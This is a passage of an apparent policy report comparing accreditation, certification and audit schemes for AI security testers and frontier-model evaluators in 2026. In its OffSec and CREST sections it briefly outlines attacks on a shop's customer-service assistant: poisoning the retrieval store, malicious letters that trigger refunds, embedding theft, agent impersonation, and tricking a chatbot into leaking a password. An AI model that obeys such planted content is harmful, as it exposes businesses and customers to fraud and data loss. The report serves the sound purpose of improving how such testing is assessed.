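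They also cite a literature review in which none of the AI red-teaming papers reported planning the engagement or scanning for vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber red-teaming papers reported attacking an AI component. Firms rarely write up routine jobs, so published papers are an imperfect guide to commercial practice. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also urges AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity's decades of experience with testing and reporting.

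This case is convincing for most of the work around the attack. A CHECK firm could hold its usual scoping meeting about the furniture assistant, agree which threats matter, and record any advice that the shop rejects. It would store the evidence and protect customers' data as it does now. If the shop rents its model, the firm would also need to check during authorisation whether the AI company's terms restrict attacks on it. Sinha and colleagues note that the leading AI companies' usage policies often don't protect researchers acting in good faith.

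The report would need a few additions, such as the model's version and settings, the number of tries and the rule for judging success. Its recommendations might also differ, because the shop probably can't patch its assistant so that it never obeys a malicious letter. It can, however, lower the refund limit or have an employee approve each payment. Security testers have some experience with problems that can't be fully patched, because certain processor flaws have no general fix either.

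Anthropic's incidents arguably support Sinha and colleagues too, since written rules of engagement should prevent misunderstandings like the one between the company and its testing partner about internet access.

Scoping, authorisation, evidence handling and reporting are mostly matters of process, so a scheme for AI testers could copy CREST's requirements for them almost unchanged. But it would need a new practical examination to find out whether a firm's testers can attack an AI system, and that examination would have to allow for chance in the system's responses. The scheme would also have to update the examination far more often than OffSec or CREST has needed to update theirs.

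## New accreditation and certificates for AI security testers

In 2026, CREST began accrediting firms that test AI systems, and OffSec began examining individuals on their ability to attack them. Both mostly extended what they already did. CREST looks at a firm's people, methods and records, while OffSec gives candidates 24 hours to break into a practice network. Other organisations have launched or announced similar-sounding schemes, but some of these assess auditors or AI products rather than skill at attacking AI systems.

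### Two CREST accreditations with similar names

CREST opened an accreditation called AI-Enabled Penetration Testing in July 2026 and another called Security Testing of AI in August. If the furniture shop described earlier wants a firm to attack its customer-service assistant, it should look for one accredited for Security Testing of AI. A firm accredited for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing has satisfied CREST about how it uses AI in its own work, for example to analyse a scan or draft a report, but it may never have attacked a chatbot.

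Buyers could easily pick the wrong accreditation. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes the July requirements as standards "to accredit AI penetration testing services", which a hurried buyer could take to mean tests of AI rather than tests that use AI. A firm that advertises a "CREST AI accreditation" could truthfully mean either.

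### Principles, a charter and the July accreditation

The July accreditation grew out of CREST's voluntary AI Principles, which were first published in March 2026 and whose current version dates from 22 May. CREST also published research that March in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used AI and 76% had increased their use over the past year.

Under the nine principles, CREST expects a firm to tell clients about any use of AI that may affect the service or their data, including whether the data may train a model. Competent staff should oversee the AI, even when it works autonomously, and intervene if necessary. The firm should keep records that let someone trace what the AI did. It should also know which outside AI companies it depends on and have a plan for when their systems fail.

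Many of these commitments apply only "where relevant" or "where practical". That is sensible in a document for firms of every size, but an assessor has to decide, for example, whether a small firm could practically have arranged a fallback. In the nine principles, CREST doesn't ask firms to measure how many flaws their AI tools find or miss.

Firms can publicly support the principles by signing CREST's AI Charter. The charter had about 60 founding signatories when CREST launched it on 12 June (Simpson, 2026, *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter*), more than 70 by 9 July (Poireault, 2026, *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms*), and more than 100 by late August. Signatories agree to recognise the principles as a practical foundation for responsible AI use and to help shape trusted services. CREST calls this a voluntary commitment,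 and a signature gives buyers no independent evidence of how a firm works.

The July accreditation adds an independent assessment. CREST wants assurance that a firm uses AI "in a controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way", according to its AI Hub. The module is optional, so a firm can keep its ordinary penetration-testing accreditation without it.

Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, told Infosecurity Magazine that the accreditation differs from voluntary agreements because it falls under CREST's complaints and disciplinary processes. For example, a firm might tell CREST that it never puts client data into public chatbots. If one of its testers then pasted the furniture shop's customer list into such a chatbot, the shop could complain and CREST could compare the tester's conduct with the firm's promise.

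More than 50 CREST members had started the accreditation process by the time applications opened on 28 July, but none had finished, according to Simpson (2026). Benson expected the first accreditation within a month and said it would be less meaningful if members took a few months longer. By early September CREST had accredited ten firms, including Closed Door Security and JUMPSEC in the UK, Packetlabs in Canada and Thoropass in the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists all ten.

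CREST normally reviews an application within six weeks, so the speed alone isn't suspicious, but the figures don't show how strict the assessment was. The 40 or so other members that had started may have been waiting for a decision, correcting their documents or appealing against a refusal.

CREST's announcement of the scheme described governance, oversight and transparency. It didn't mention a trial requiring a firm's AI tools to find planted flaws, as a scanning product must before it joins the payment card industry's list. A client can therefore expect someone to supervise the AI but can't tell how good the AI is. If the firm replaced a strong agent with a weak one, its tests might get worse even if its supervision stayed just as good.

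### How much testing firms let AI do

CREST later surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, with a focus on finance. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) reports that 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI, and 65% expected it to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year. They used it most for reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance.

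Of the providers that run tests for regulated firms, 11 said whether they let AI carry out testing activities autonomously, and none did. One provider of commercial tests did. Using the kind of agent that solved AISI's Zero Energy network without human help was therefore still far from normal practice, at least among these providers.

The providers seemed more worried about client data than about autonomy. When asked which uses of AI most clearly need a client's explicit approval, 92% chose sending client information to an outside AI service, and only 62% chose autonomous testing. The other 38% may still think a client should have some say over an autonomous test, since the question was about the clearest cases. Still, 62% looks low after a summer in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests.

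Human supervision can also distort a test. Suppose an AI agent steals a bank employee's password at midnight but has to wait until nine in the morning for a tester to approve the next step. The bank's security team gets nine extra hours to notice the theft, so its defences may look better than they are. CREST recommends that firms document such changes to the testing conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions.

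Among the same providers, 88% expected more demand for testers with AI-specific skills, 85% expected more AI-related requirements in procurement, and 81% expected more clients to ask how they use AI. These are forecasts by a small group of sellers. "AI-specific skills" could mean skill in using AI, attacking it, or both. 92% rated checking AI's technical output as essential for the coming year.

### What CREST assesses in firms that test AI

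Security Testing of AI is the scheme for firms that attack AI systems. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, CREST assesses:

- the technical expertise of the firm and the competence of its practitioners
- its testing methods and tools
- its governance and quality controls
- how it identifies and evaluates risks specific to AI
- the evidence behind its conclusions

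CREST expects a firm to consider the whole system around the model. In the furniture shop, that includes the shop's instructions to the assistant, the store of returns policies and customers' letters, any memory of earlier conversations, and the tools that look up orders and pay refunds. It also includes systems that act on the assistant's output. If the shop's accounting software automatically accepts every refund the assistant approves, a tester should find out what happens when the assistant approves a false one.

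This scope suits a security test but covers little of the wider work of AI red teaming. A firm could meet every requirement on the list without having a clinician to judge a hospital chatbot's advice.

The requirement to support conclusions with evidence could be the most useful one, if CREST applies it strictly. Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack seemed to work almost always or almost never depending on how they scored it, so a success rate alone could mislead a client. An assessor could ask for a sample report and check that it gives the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the model version.

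In July, Simpson promised "technology-agnostic" requirements for testing AI-enabled systems, but CREST then launched the accreditation for generative AI and systems based on large language models. A bank that uses an older kind of machine-learning model to detect fraud should therefore ask whether the accreditation covers testing that model.

### Documents or a practical test

Benson said that offering AI security testing differs from "demonstrating the ability to deliver it effectively", and that providers could now "demonstrate their technical capabilities through independent assessment". The assessment might involve an assessor watching a firm's testers attack a practice assistant, or the firm might send CREST its methods, details of its staff's experience and some old reports.

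The second reading seems more likely. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* and IoT Insider list much the same requirements as Tarre, and none of the three mentions a practice target. CREST doesn't require a practical attack for ordinary penetration-testing accreditation either, but it does require a technical assessment for vulnerability assessment, so it has some experience of assessing more than documents.

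The difference matters more for AI than for ordinary networks. Most penetration-testing firms have years of reports to show an assessor, but many have only recently begun to test AI systems. A firm could describe a convincing method by adapting public lists of AI threats without ever having made an assistant misuse a tool. An assessor would discover this in an afternoon by having the firm test a practice version of the furniture assistant.

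### Who can apply

CREST members and other firms can apply, but they must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This requirement is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' argument that AI red teaming is a specialised form of ordinary red teaming.

The rule makes entry harder for specialists. Suppose five machine-learning researchers set up a company that is very good at getting models to misbehave but has never tested a network. They can't get CREST's AI accreditation without meeting its requirements for penetration testing. They could hire penetration testers or work under an accredited firm, but a buyer who considered only accredited firms wouldn't hire them directly.

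Individual testers probably don't need a particular certificate. CREST's existing accreditations don't require staff to hold CREST certificates. If CREST applies the same policy here, the competence of a firm's AI testers will depend heavily on how well an assessor can judge experience in a very new field.

CREST developed the standard with its AI Working Group, which draws on the industry. At the launch, member firms Sentrium and wizlynx group praised it, and Sentrium said it intended to apply. As with CREST's other standards, praise from members is weak evidence that the assessment is demanding.

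CREST plans to add AI requirements to four more services, including incident response and threat intelligence. These requirements will also cover how firms use AI in their own services, so buyers will have to tell apart a larger number of similar names.

### OffSec's AI examination

OffSec's certificate for individuals is OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI). The company launched its preparatory course, AI-300, on 31 March 2026 and offered the first examination dates from 15 July. OffSec's *AI-300* gives a starting price of $1,749 and estimates 50 to 100 hours of study.

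The syllabus published by OffSec (2026) has 11 modules, most of which teach a way to attack AI systems. Several would apply to the furniture shop:

- In retrieval-augmented generation, the model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker could plant a false returns policy in the assistant's document store.
- Software often searches such a store using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An attacker who steals the embeddings may be able to reconstruct parts of customers' letters.
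- If the shop uses one agent to talk to customers and another to approve refunds, an attacker might impersonate the agent that talks to customers.
- An attacker might also tamper with a model or dataset before the shop installs it.

Other modules cover the servers that run AI systems, how to find those systems on a network, and threat modelling, which means working out what an attacker would want and how they might get it. None covers testing whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or helps with weapons. So despite its title, OSAI is a certificate in AI security testing, which is only part of AI red teaming.

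The examination resembles OSCP. Candidates have 24 hours to attack a private network while a proctor watches remotely, then another 24 hours to upload a report. The network has ten machines. Six form two chains of three, and each chain starts at a machine that anyone on the internet could reach. A candidate might trick a public chatbot into revealing a password, then use it to log in to an internal server. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts. Once inside the network, candidates can also reach a separate AI machine.

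The remaining two machines have no deliberate weakness and earn no points. OffSec added them for realism. OSCP candidates know that every machine has a way in, and the two added machines fix a small part of that problem. OSAI candidates know that two machines earn no points but not which two, so they have to decide when to give up on a target, as testers do at work.

### How many points come from AI

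Each machine with an AI weakness on the two chains is worth 15 points, and each with a traditional weakness is worth 10. The separate AI machine is worth 15 and the domain controller 5. OffSec doesn't state how many of the six chain machines have AI weaknesses, but the total of 100 points settles it. If the number is *a*:

15*a* + 10(6 − *a*) + 15 + 5 = 100

This gives *a* = 4. With the separate machine, the network has five AI targets worth 75 points, and the other targets are worth 25.

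The pass mark is also 75. A candidate who successfully attacked only three of the five AI machines could score at most 70 points, 45 from those machines and 25 from everything else, so anyone who passes has succeeded against at least four. This makes OSAI much better evidence of skill at attacking AI than a general security certificate with a few AI questions.

Nobody can pass by completing only one chain, either. Even if all three machines on it had AI weaknesses, the chain, the separate machine and the domain controller would add up to only 65 points. Candidates have to make progress from both starting points, which takes a little more breadth than following one route to the end.

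As in OSCP, though, they need only one way into each machine, so a pass gives no detection rate.

### Reports on attacks that don't always work

OffSec wants a report so detailed that a competent reader can repeat each attack by copying and pasting. That works well for a website bug that behaves the same way every time. But a model may respond differently to the same text, so a grader could copy a candidate's successful prompt exactly and get a refusal.

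OffSec may have avoided this problem by choosing weaknesses that can be exploited reliably. Its exam guide doesn't explain how graders treat an attack that works only some of the time. Reliable targets would make marking fairer, but candidates would get less practice at deciding how many times to try an attack before telling a client that it failed.

### An examination with AI's help

OffSec bans chatbots in its OSCP exam but encourages them in its OSAI exam, which it designed for candidates who use AI at every stage. It warns that anyone who doesn't will probably find it "extremely challenging". OSAI candidates can use any tool but can't get help from other people.

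This is closer to how many firms now work, but an OSAI pass reflects both the candidate and the AI she used. Two equally skilled people could get different results because one paid for a better model.

A strong enough agent might do most of the OSAI exam for a candidate. GPT-6.2 Astra usually solved AISI's Zero Energy network well within the exam's 24-hour limit, although that network differs from the exam's and AISI had turned off safeguards that might make an ordinary candidate's chatbot refuse to help. Even so, OffSec will have to keep checking that its targets are too hard for an agent working alone. Otherwise, the certificate will mainly show that the holder could pay for an agent.

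OSAI also rewards good supervision of AI only indirectly. Candidates lose time if their agent reports a false weakness, but the guide doesn't mention losing points for it. They also don't have to show a client which parts of the network the agent left untested.

### Certificates and completion letters

As with OSCP and OSCP+, people who pass receive both OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which lasts three years. They can renew OSAI+ through any of three continuing-education routes, so the exam date again matters more to a buyer than whether the tester holds OSAI+.

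Most candidates who fail an OffSec exam can buy another attempt after a waiting period. OffSec's guide gives no pass rate for OSAI, so buyers can't tell how selective the certification is or how much candidates benefit from repeated attempts.

People who take OffSec's AI-300 course but skip the examination can ask for a formal completion letter to claim professional-development credits, if they submit correct solutions to at least 80% of the laboratory exercises in each topic. The letter shows that they have done practical work on AI systems. But the course material taught them what to look for in each exercise, and they haven't had to break into an unfamiliar network in 24 hours, as the examination requires. "Completed AI-300" on a tester's CV may mean that they finished the course or that they passed the examination, so an employer should ask to see the OSAI certificate.

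### ISC2's planned certificate

ISC2, the organisation behind the CISSP security certificate, is preparing an AI security examination. It announced the project on 26 October 2026, when its chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that the certificate "doesn't even have a name yet" (*First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, 2026). ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers to take a trial version in December and hoped to open the examination in the first quarter of 2027.

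The examination covers six areas, including governance, data protection, secure design and incident response. Only one covers testing, along with threats and managing an AI system over its lifetime. ISC2 intends the certificate mainly for people who secure AI systems, rather than people whose job is to attack them. It could help the furniture shop choose someone to redesign its assistant after it did badly in a test, but it would be weaker evidence that someone could carry out the test.

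Candidates will need four years of relevant paid work, including two years in cybersecurity and one year in at least two of the examination's areas. But a current CISSP can replace the whole requirement. An experienced network-security manager with a CISSP could therefore take the examination without ever having worked on an AI system, and the examination questions would be the only way to detect this.

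ISC2's trial is a more interesting precedent than the syllabus. ISC2 says it will use the results to evaluate whether the examination measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". With 3,000 candidates, it could find questions that experts get wrong as often as beginners and remove them before anyone pays for the certificate. But ISC2 would also need to measure some of the candidates' work separately to learn whether the examination predicts good work.

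### Auditors of AI agents

In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. AIUC accredits firms to assess agents against the standard, and it has tried watching a firm carry out a real job, which CREST doesn't do in an ordinary application. Because these firms check products against written requirements, "accredit" fits ISO/IEC's definition better here than it does for most penetration testers.

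One of the first was Sensiba, an American accounting firm. According to its announcement (Sensiba, 2026), it received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. AIUC then observed it in a "witness audit" of Cresta, which makes an AI platform for customer service, and Sensiba became fully accredited by early November.

An observer can see things that a firm's written method doesn't show, such as whether an auditor opens the agent's logs or just accepts the client's description of them. But Sensiba knew that AIUC was watching, and a firm will take extra care when it is watched. A single audit also can't show how the firm behaves when it has many clients and a tight deadline.

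Sensiba's accreditation doesn't show that its staff can attack an AI agent. Its auditors review the agent's code, settings and logs, while AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of adversarial prompts. This lets AIUC test every agent in a similar way, whichever auditor the client chooses. But if AIUC's prompts missed an important kind of attack, every certificate could have the same gap. The auditors might be reluctant to point it out, because they depend on AIUC for their accreditation.

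### National schemes and product certificates

In September 2026, NCSC published the first documents for a new scheme, Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS). Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme* explains that NCSC will approve firms to simulate realistic attacks on high-risk organisations, such as government departments and operators of essential services. A simulation typically takes 8 to 12 weeks and has no fixed script. The scheme also sets standards for people in key roles.

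CyAS shows whether an organisation can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. NCSC didn't create it to certify AI testers. Its flexible method should let a provider attack through a department's AI assistant if that is the best way in. But a provider that found an easier route through an old server might never touch the assistant, so a department worried specifically about the assistant would still need a separate test.

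The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explores ways to support a high-quality market for outside checks on AI more broadly. It is a policy paper, not a scheme that testers can join.

Some new schemes certify AI products instead of the people who test them. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched in October 2026. One measures how well a language model application performs, for example whether its answers are correct and consistent with the facts. The furniture assistant might do very well on this and still pay a refund to anyone who uploads the right letter. Another certifies how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. The third, for high-risk biometric systems, is a pilot, and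 it can't yet provide the formal certification that EU law requires because BSI is still waiting for official designation.

The table sets out what each scheme verifies and its status in late 2026.

| Scheme | Status | Applies to | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST AI Charter | Operating | Firm | Nothing independently; the firm declares support for CREST's principles |
| CREST AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Operating since July 2026 | Firm | Controlled and supervised use of AI in the firm's own tests |
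| CREST Security Testing of AI | Open to applications since August 2026 | Firm | Competence, methods, governance, tools and evidence for testing generative AI systems |
| OSAI and OSAI+ | Operating; examinations since July 2026 | Person | Ability to break into a practice network with AI weaknesses, with AI's help |
| OffSec completion letter | Operating | Person | Completion of most of the course's exercises |
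| ISC2 AI security certificate | Pilot; due in early 2027 | Person | Competence in securing AI systems, with testing as one part |
| AIUC-1 assessor accreditation | Operating | Audit firm | Ability to audit an AI agent, including one observed audit |
| NCSC CyAS | First documents published in September 2026 | Firm and people in key roles | Ability to simulate attacks on high-risk organisations |
| BSI assessment of language-model applications | Operating since October 2026 | AI product | Performance, such as correct and consistent answers |

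## Who may evaluate and audit frontier AI models

Companies that build frontier models hire outsiders to check them, and in 2026 American lawmakers began to decide who those outsiders may be. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California will keep a public register of AI auditors and give some of them separate status as experts. A voluntary European Union code already sets conditions for outside evaluators, and six American companies have signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. None of these texts requires auditors or evaluators to pass a practical skills test.

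### Testing a model and auditing its developer

An evaluator tests the model, for example by giving it a hundred hacking tasks and counting how many it completes, or by having a virologist judge whether its answers would help someone make a weapon. An auditor checks whether the company that built the model keeps its promises and whether its controls work.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that can complete expert-level hacking tasks. An evaluator would test whether a new model can complete them. An auditor would check that the developer ran the tests before the release, that a senior manager reviewed the results, and that engineers switched on the safeguards. The auditor might do this well without knowing how to hack, and might discover that the company ignored accurate test results, which the evaluator might never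 learn.

Auditing and evaluation overlap when an auditor checks whether a safeguard works, because the best test may be to attack it. Auditors may therefore need an evaluator's skills even if the rules for auditors don't mention them.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires some AI companies to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

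The audit covers the act's rules on safety frameworks. A developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year, but it chooses its own thresholds for when a model's abilities become dangerous. The auditor therefore largely checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a lax threshold could get a good audit by sticking to it.

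The act requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to summarise their involvement when it releases a model. It sets no qualifications for these evaluators, so it regulates them less closely than the people who check compliance.

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm that had hired two AI safety researchers on contract could argue that it qualifies. Under the act, no agency approves auditors, so the developer decides whether a firm is competent when hiring it.

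A developer that chooses a poor auditor may face the consequences itself. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor has no state approval to lose, although a poor audit could damage its reputation.

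The act forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. It doesn't expressly stop an auditor from checking controls that it helped to design, or from assigning someone who left the developer last month. A court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest, but the act doesn't define the term. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff in its report.

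The report must also list the people who carried out the audit and describe their method and the kind of information they saw. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days, with redactions to protect trade secrets and similar information. This gives outsiders some basis for judging the auditor's work, whereas a buyer never sees NCSC's reviews of a CHECK firm's reports. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits protect valuable secrets but make it harder for anyone to re-examine the evidence later.

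### California's experts

CIO Dive reported that California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors on the same day in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for experts, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

SB 813 calls the experts independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant can be an individual, partnership, university, non-profit or company. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and supply documents that let the agency verify the application.

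The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approval. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency could add a practical test, but the law doesn't require one. Without a test, IVOs would qualify mostly on documents, as CREST's penetration-testing firms do.

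An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result. It should also not depend on that company for its operations or management.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, taking into account failures such as false statements in an application, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that raises reasonable doubts about the IVO's competence. An IVO that repeatedly overlooked dangerous abilities could in principle lose its status this way, but someone would first have to discover what it had overlooked.

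SB 813 fits evaluators better than the Illinois act does, because its criteria concern the ability to assess risk. However, its definitions are awkward. An IVO is a kind of "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who audits the controls needed to comply with state law. But under a later section, an IVO doesn't have to conduct compliance audits to register. The legislature apparently wanted to admit organisations that only test models, and the agency will have to make that clear.

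No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that the company had an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that under an earlier version of the bill, a developer whose model had a certificate would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a much stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier.

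### California's register

AB 1405 makes registration compulsory, but it requires less evidence of expertise. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It isn't limited to audits of frontier models, and it probably doesn't cover the work of a laboratory that only measures what a model can do.

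To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), also requires the auditor to explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of its methods. This rule is useful because the agency will publish the answers, so if an auditor claims to detect, say, 90% of failures, competitors can read its basis for the claim.

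The agency doesn't have to check whether the reason is any good before it issues a registration number. An auditor must give each audit a team with the necessary knowledge and skills, but nobody tests the team. The agency will state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement. But auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, and some clients will probably mistake the number for a mark of quality.

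The rules on conflicts are much more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it can't audit a system or control that it helped design. It also can't assign anyone who, while working for the client in the previous 12 months, had a significant part in the matter under audit.

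It is easier to move from the auditor to the client. An individual can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit, but may do so afterwards. An earlier version of the bill required a 12-month gap. Under the final version, an auditor could apply to the client days after approving its controls. She might be lenient during the audit in the hope of getting that job, even if she never discusses it with the client.

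Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. An auditor who commits a violation can be removed after having a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can mostly follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. This spares accountants from following two sets of rules, but a complaint about an accountant's audit of an AI system may go to a board whose main expertise is in accounting.

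AB 1405 requires the auditor to tell the client which matters within the scope were not assessed and to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access. The same requirement would improve many penetration-test reports, because the client could tell whether the tester found no problems in an area or didn't examine it. AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish the auditor's report.

### Evaluators under the EU code

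The European Union's Code of Practice is mainly about evaluating models. It helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting call the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

A company that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agrees that qualified, independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, will evaluate its model. Under Appendix 3.5, these outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. To test whether its model could help make a biological weapon, for example, a company would need an evaluator with expertise in biology as well as AI.

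The developer decides who meets these conditions. The code doesn't create an examination or a list of approved evaluators, so evaluators have no approved status that could be revoked. The code's independence requirement is also much less detailed than California's rules on former employers and auditing one's own work.

A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is as safe as another model that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the safety comparison depends partly on how the two models perform on benchmarks. The second exception is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but a company could set its requirements so high that nobody meets them. A public list of qualified evaluators would make it harder for a company to claim that it can't find one.

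Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed external evaluation because outsiders bring a broader range of expertise and make the results easier to trust. Who chooses the evaluator affects that trust more than it affects the expertise.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is two pages long and creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

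Each company that signed the White House's AI accord committed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. The outsider's task is closer to an audit than an evaluation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's wording, under which the outsider assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A thorough auditor would probably test the model, but an auditor could also just interview staff and read logs.

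Under the accord, each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method. The published commitments don't define "independent", set a standard of competence or provide for removing an auditor who does poor work. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could fill some of these gaps, but those standards would come from the companies being audited.

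The board committee is the most useful safeguard. If an auditor reports only to the executives responsible for a release, those executives can bury an unwelcome finding. Directors outside management are better placed to demand a response, although they may know less about the technology.

Illinois lets a developer comply with some federal rules instead of the state's own act, if the state considers them equivalent and they require independent audits. The accord probably won't qualify because it is voluntary. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which was still a discussion draft in June, might qualify. It would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire as auditors (DLA Piper, 2026).

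| Rule | What the outsider examines | Who approves the outsider | Required test of skill | How the outsider can lose status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance | Nobody except the developer | None | No official status to lose |
| California SB 813 | The risks of a model or system | A state agency | None, but the agency could add one | Suspension or termination |
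| California AB 1405 | Controls needed to comply with state law | A state agency registers auditors | None | Removal from the register |
| EU Code of Practice | The model | Nobody except the developer | None | No official status to lose |
| White House accord | The developer's controls | Nobody except the developer | None | No official status to lose |

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can follow a model through its development, instead of receiving it finished with perhaps only a few days to test it before release.

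Working so closely with the developer also puts an evaluator's independence at risk. She may come to see the developer's staff as colleagues, and she depends on them for access every day. To judge her independence, an outsider would need to know who selected her, who pays her, whether the developer can dismiss her, and whether she can publish her findings without its permission. Outsiders can't learn this from a developer's promise to admit evaluators unless it also publishes the terms. Neither the Illinois act nor the White House accord gives anyone outside the developer a say in choosing the evaluator.

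The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI models, addresses some of these problems in its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. These conditions make it harder for a developer to control the result, but they don't show that an evaluator is skilled, because an evaluator with full access and complete independence could still run a badly designed test.

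*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), grades audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The levels would help readers see that "independently audited" can describe very different amounts of work. Because they grade only the audit, a scheme would still need a way to find out which auditors can carry out audits at the higher levels.

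### What the ISO standards could add

Two international standards already cover the competence of organisations that test or certify others. ISO/IEC 17025 suits evaluators because it is for testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 42006 suits auditors because it is for organisations that certify how companies manage AI.

A laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 has to show that its methods suit their purpose, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and compare its performance with that of other laboratories where it can. An accreditation body approves it for particular kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water isn't automatically accredited to test the strength of steel.

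Comparing laboratories would be especially useful for AI. Suppose ten of them try the same attack 100 times each on identical copies of a model, and the attack's true success rate is 10%. Chance alone gives their results a standard deviation of:

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

Nearly all of the laboratories should therefore report a rate between 4% and 16%. If one reported 30%, it would probably have set up the test or defined success differently. An accreditation body could require that laboratory to find the cause before evaluating anyone's model.

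This works because the laboratories share a target, a method and a rule for success. Comparing them would be much harder on an open question, such as whether a model could help a terrorist. Two good laboratories might choose different tasks and reach different conclusions, and they would have no sample with a known answer to check against, as laboratories testing water for lead do. An accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 might therefore cover a few repeatable tests and leave out the judgement that a developer most needs, but a company could still advertise that an accredited laboratory had evaluated its model.

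ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A management system consists of the policies, responsibilities and reviews that a company uses to control its AI work. The requirements cover auditors' competence and how certifiers run their audits. Meeting them would prepare an auditor well for parts of the Illinois audit, which includes a detailed assessment of a developer's internal controls, but less well for judging the quality of the developer's tests of biological risk.

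### The case for waiting

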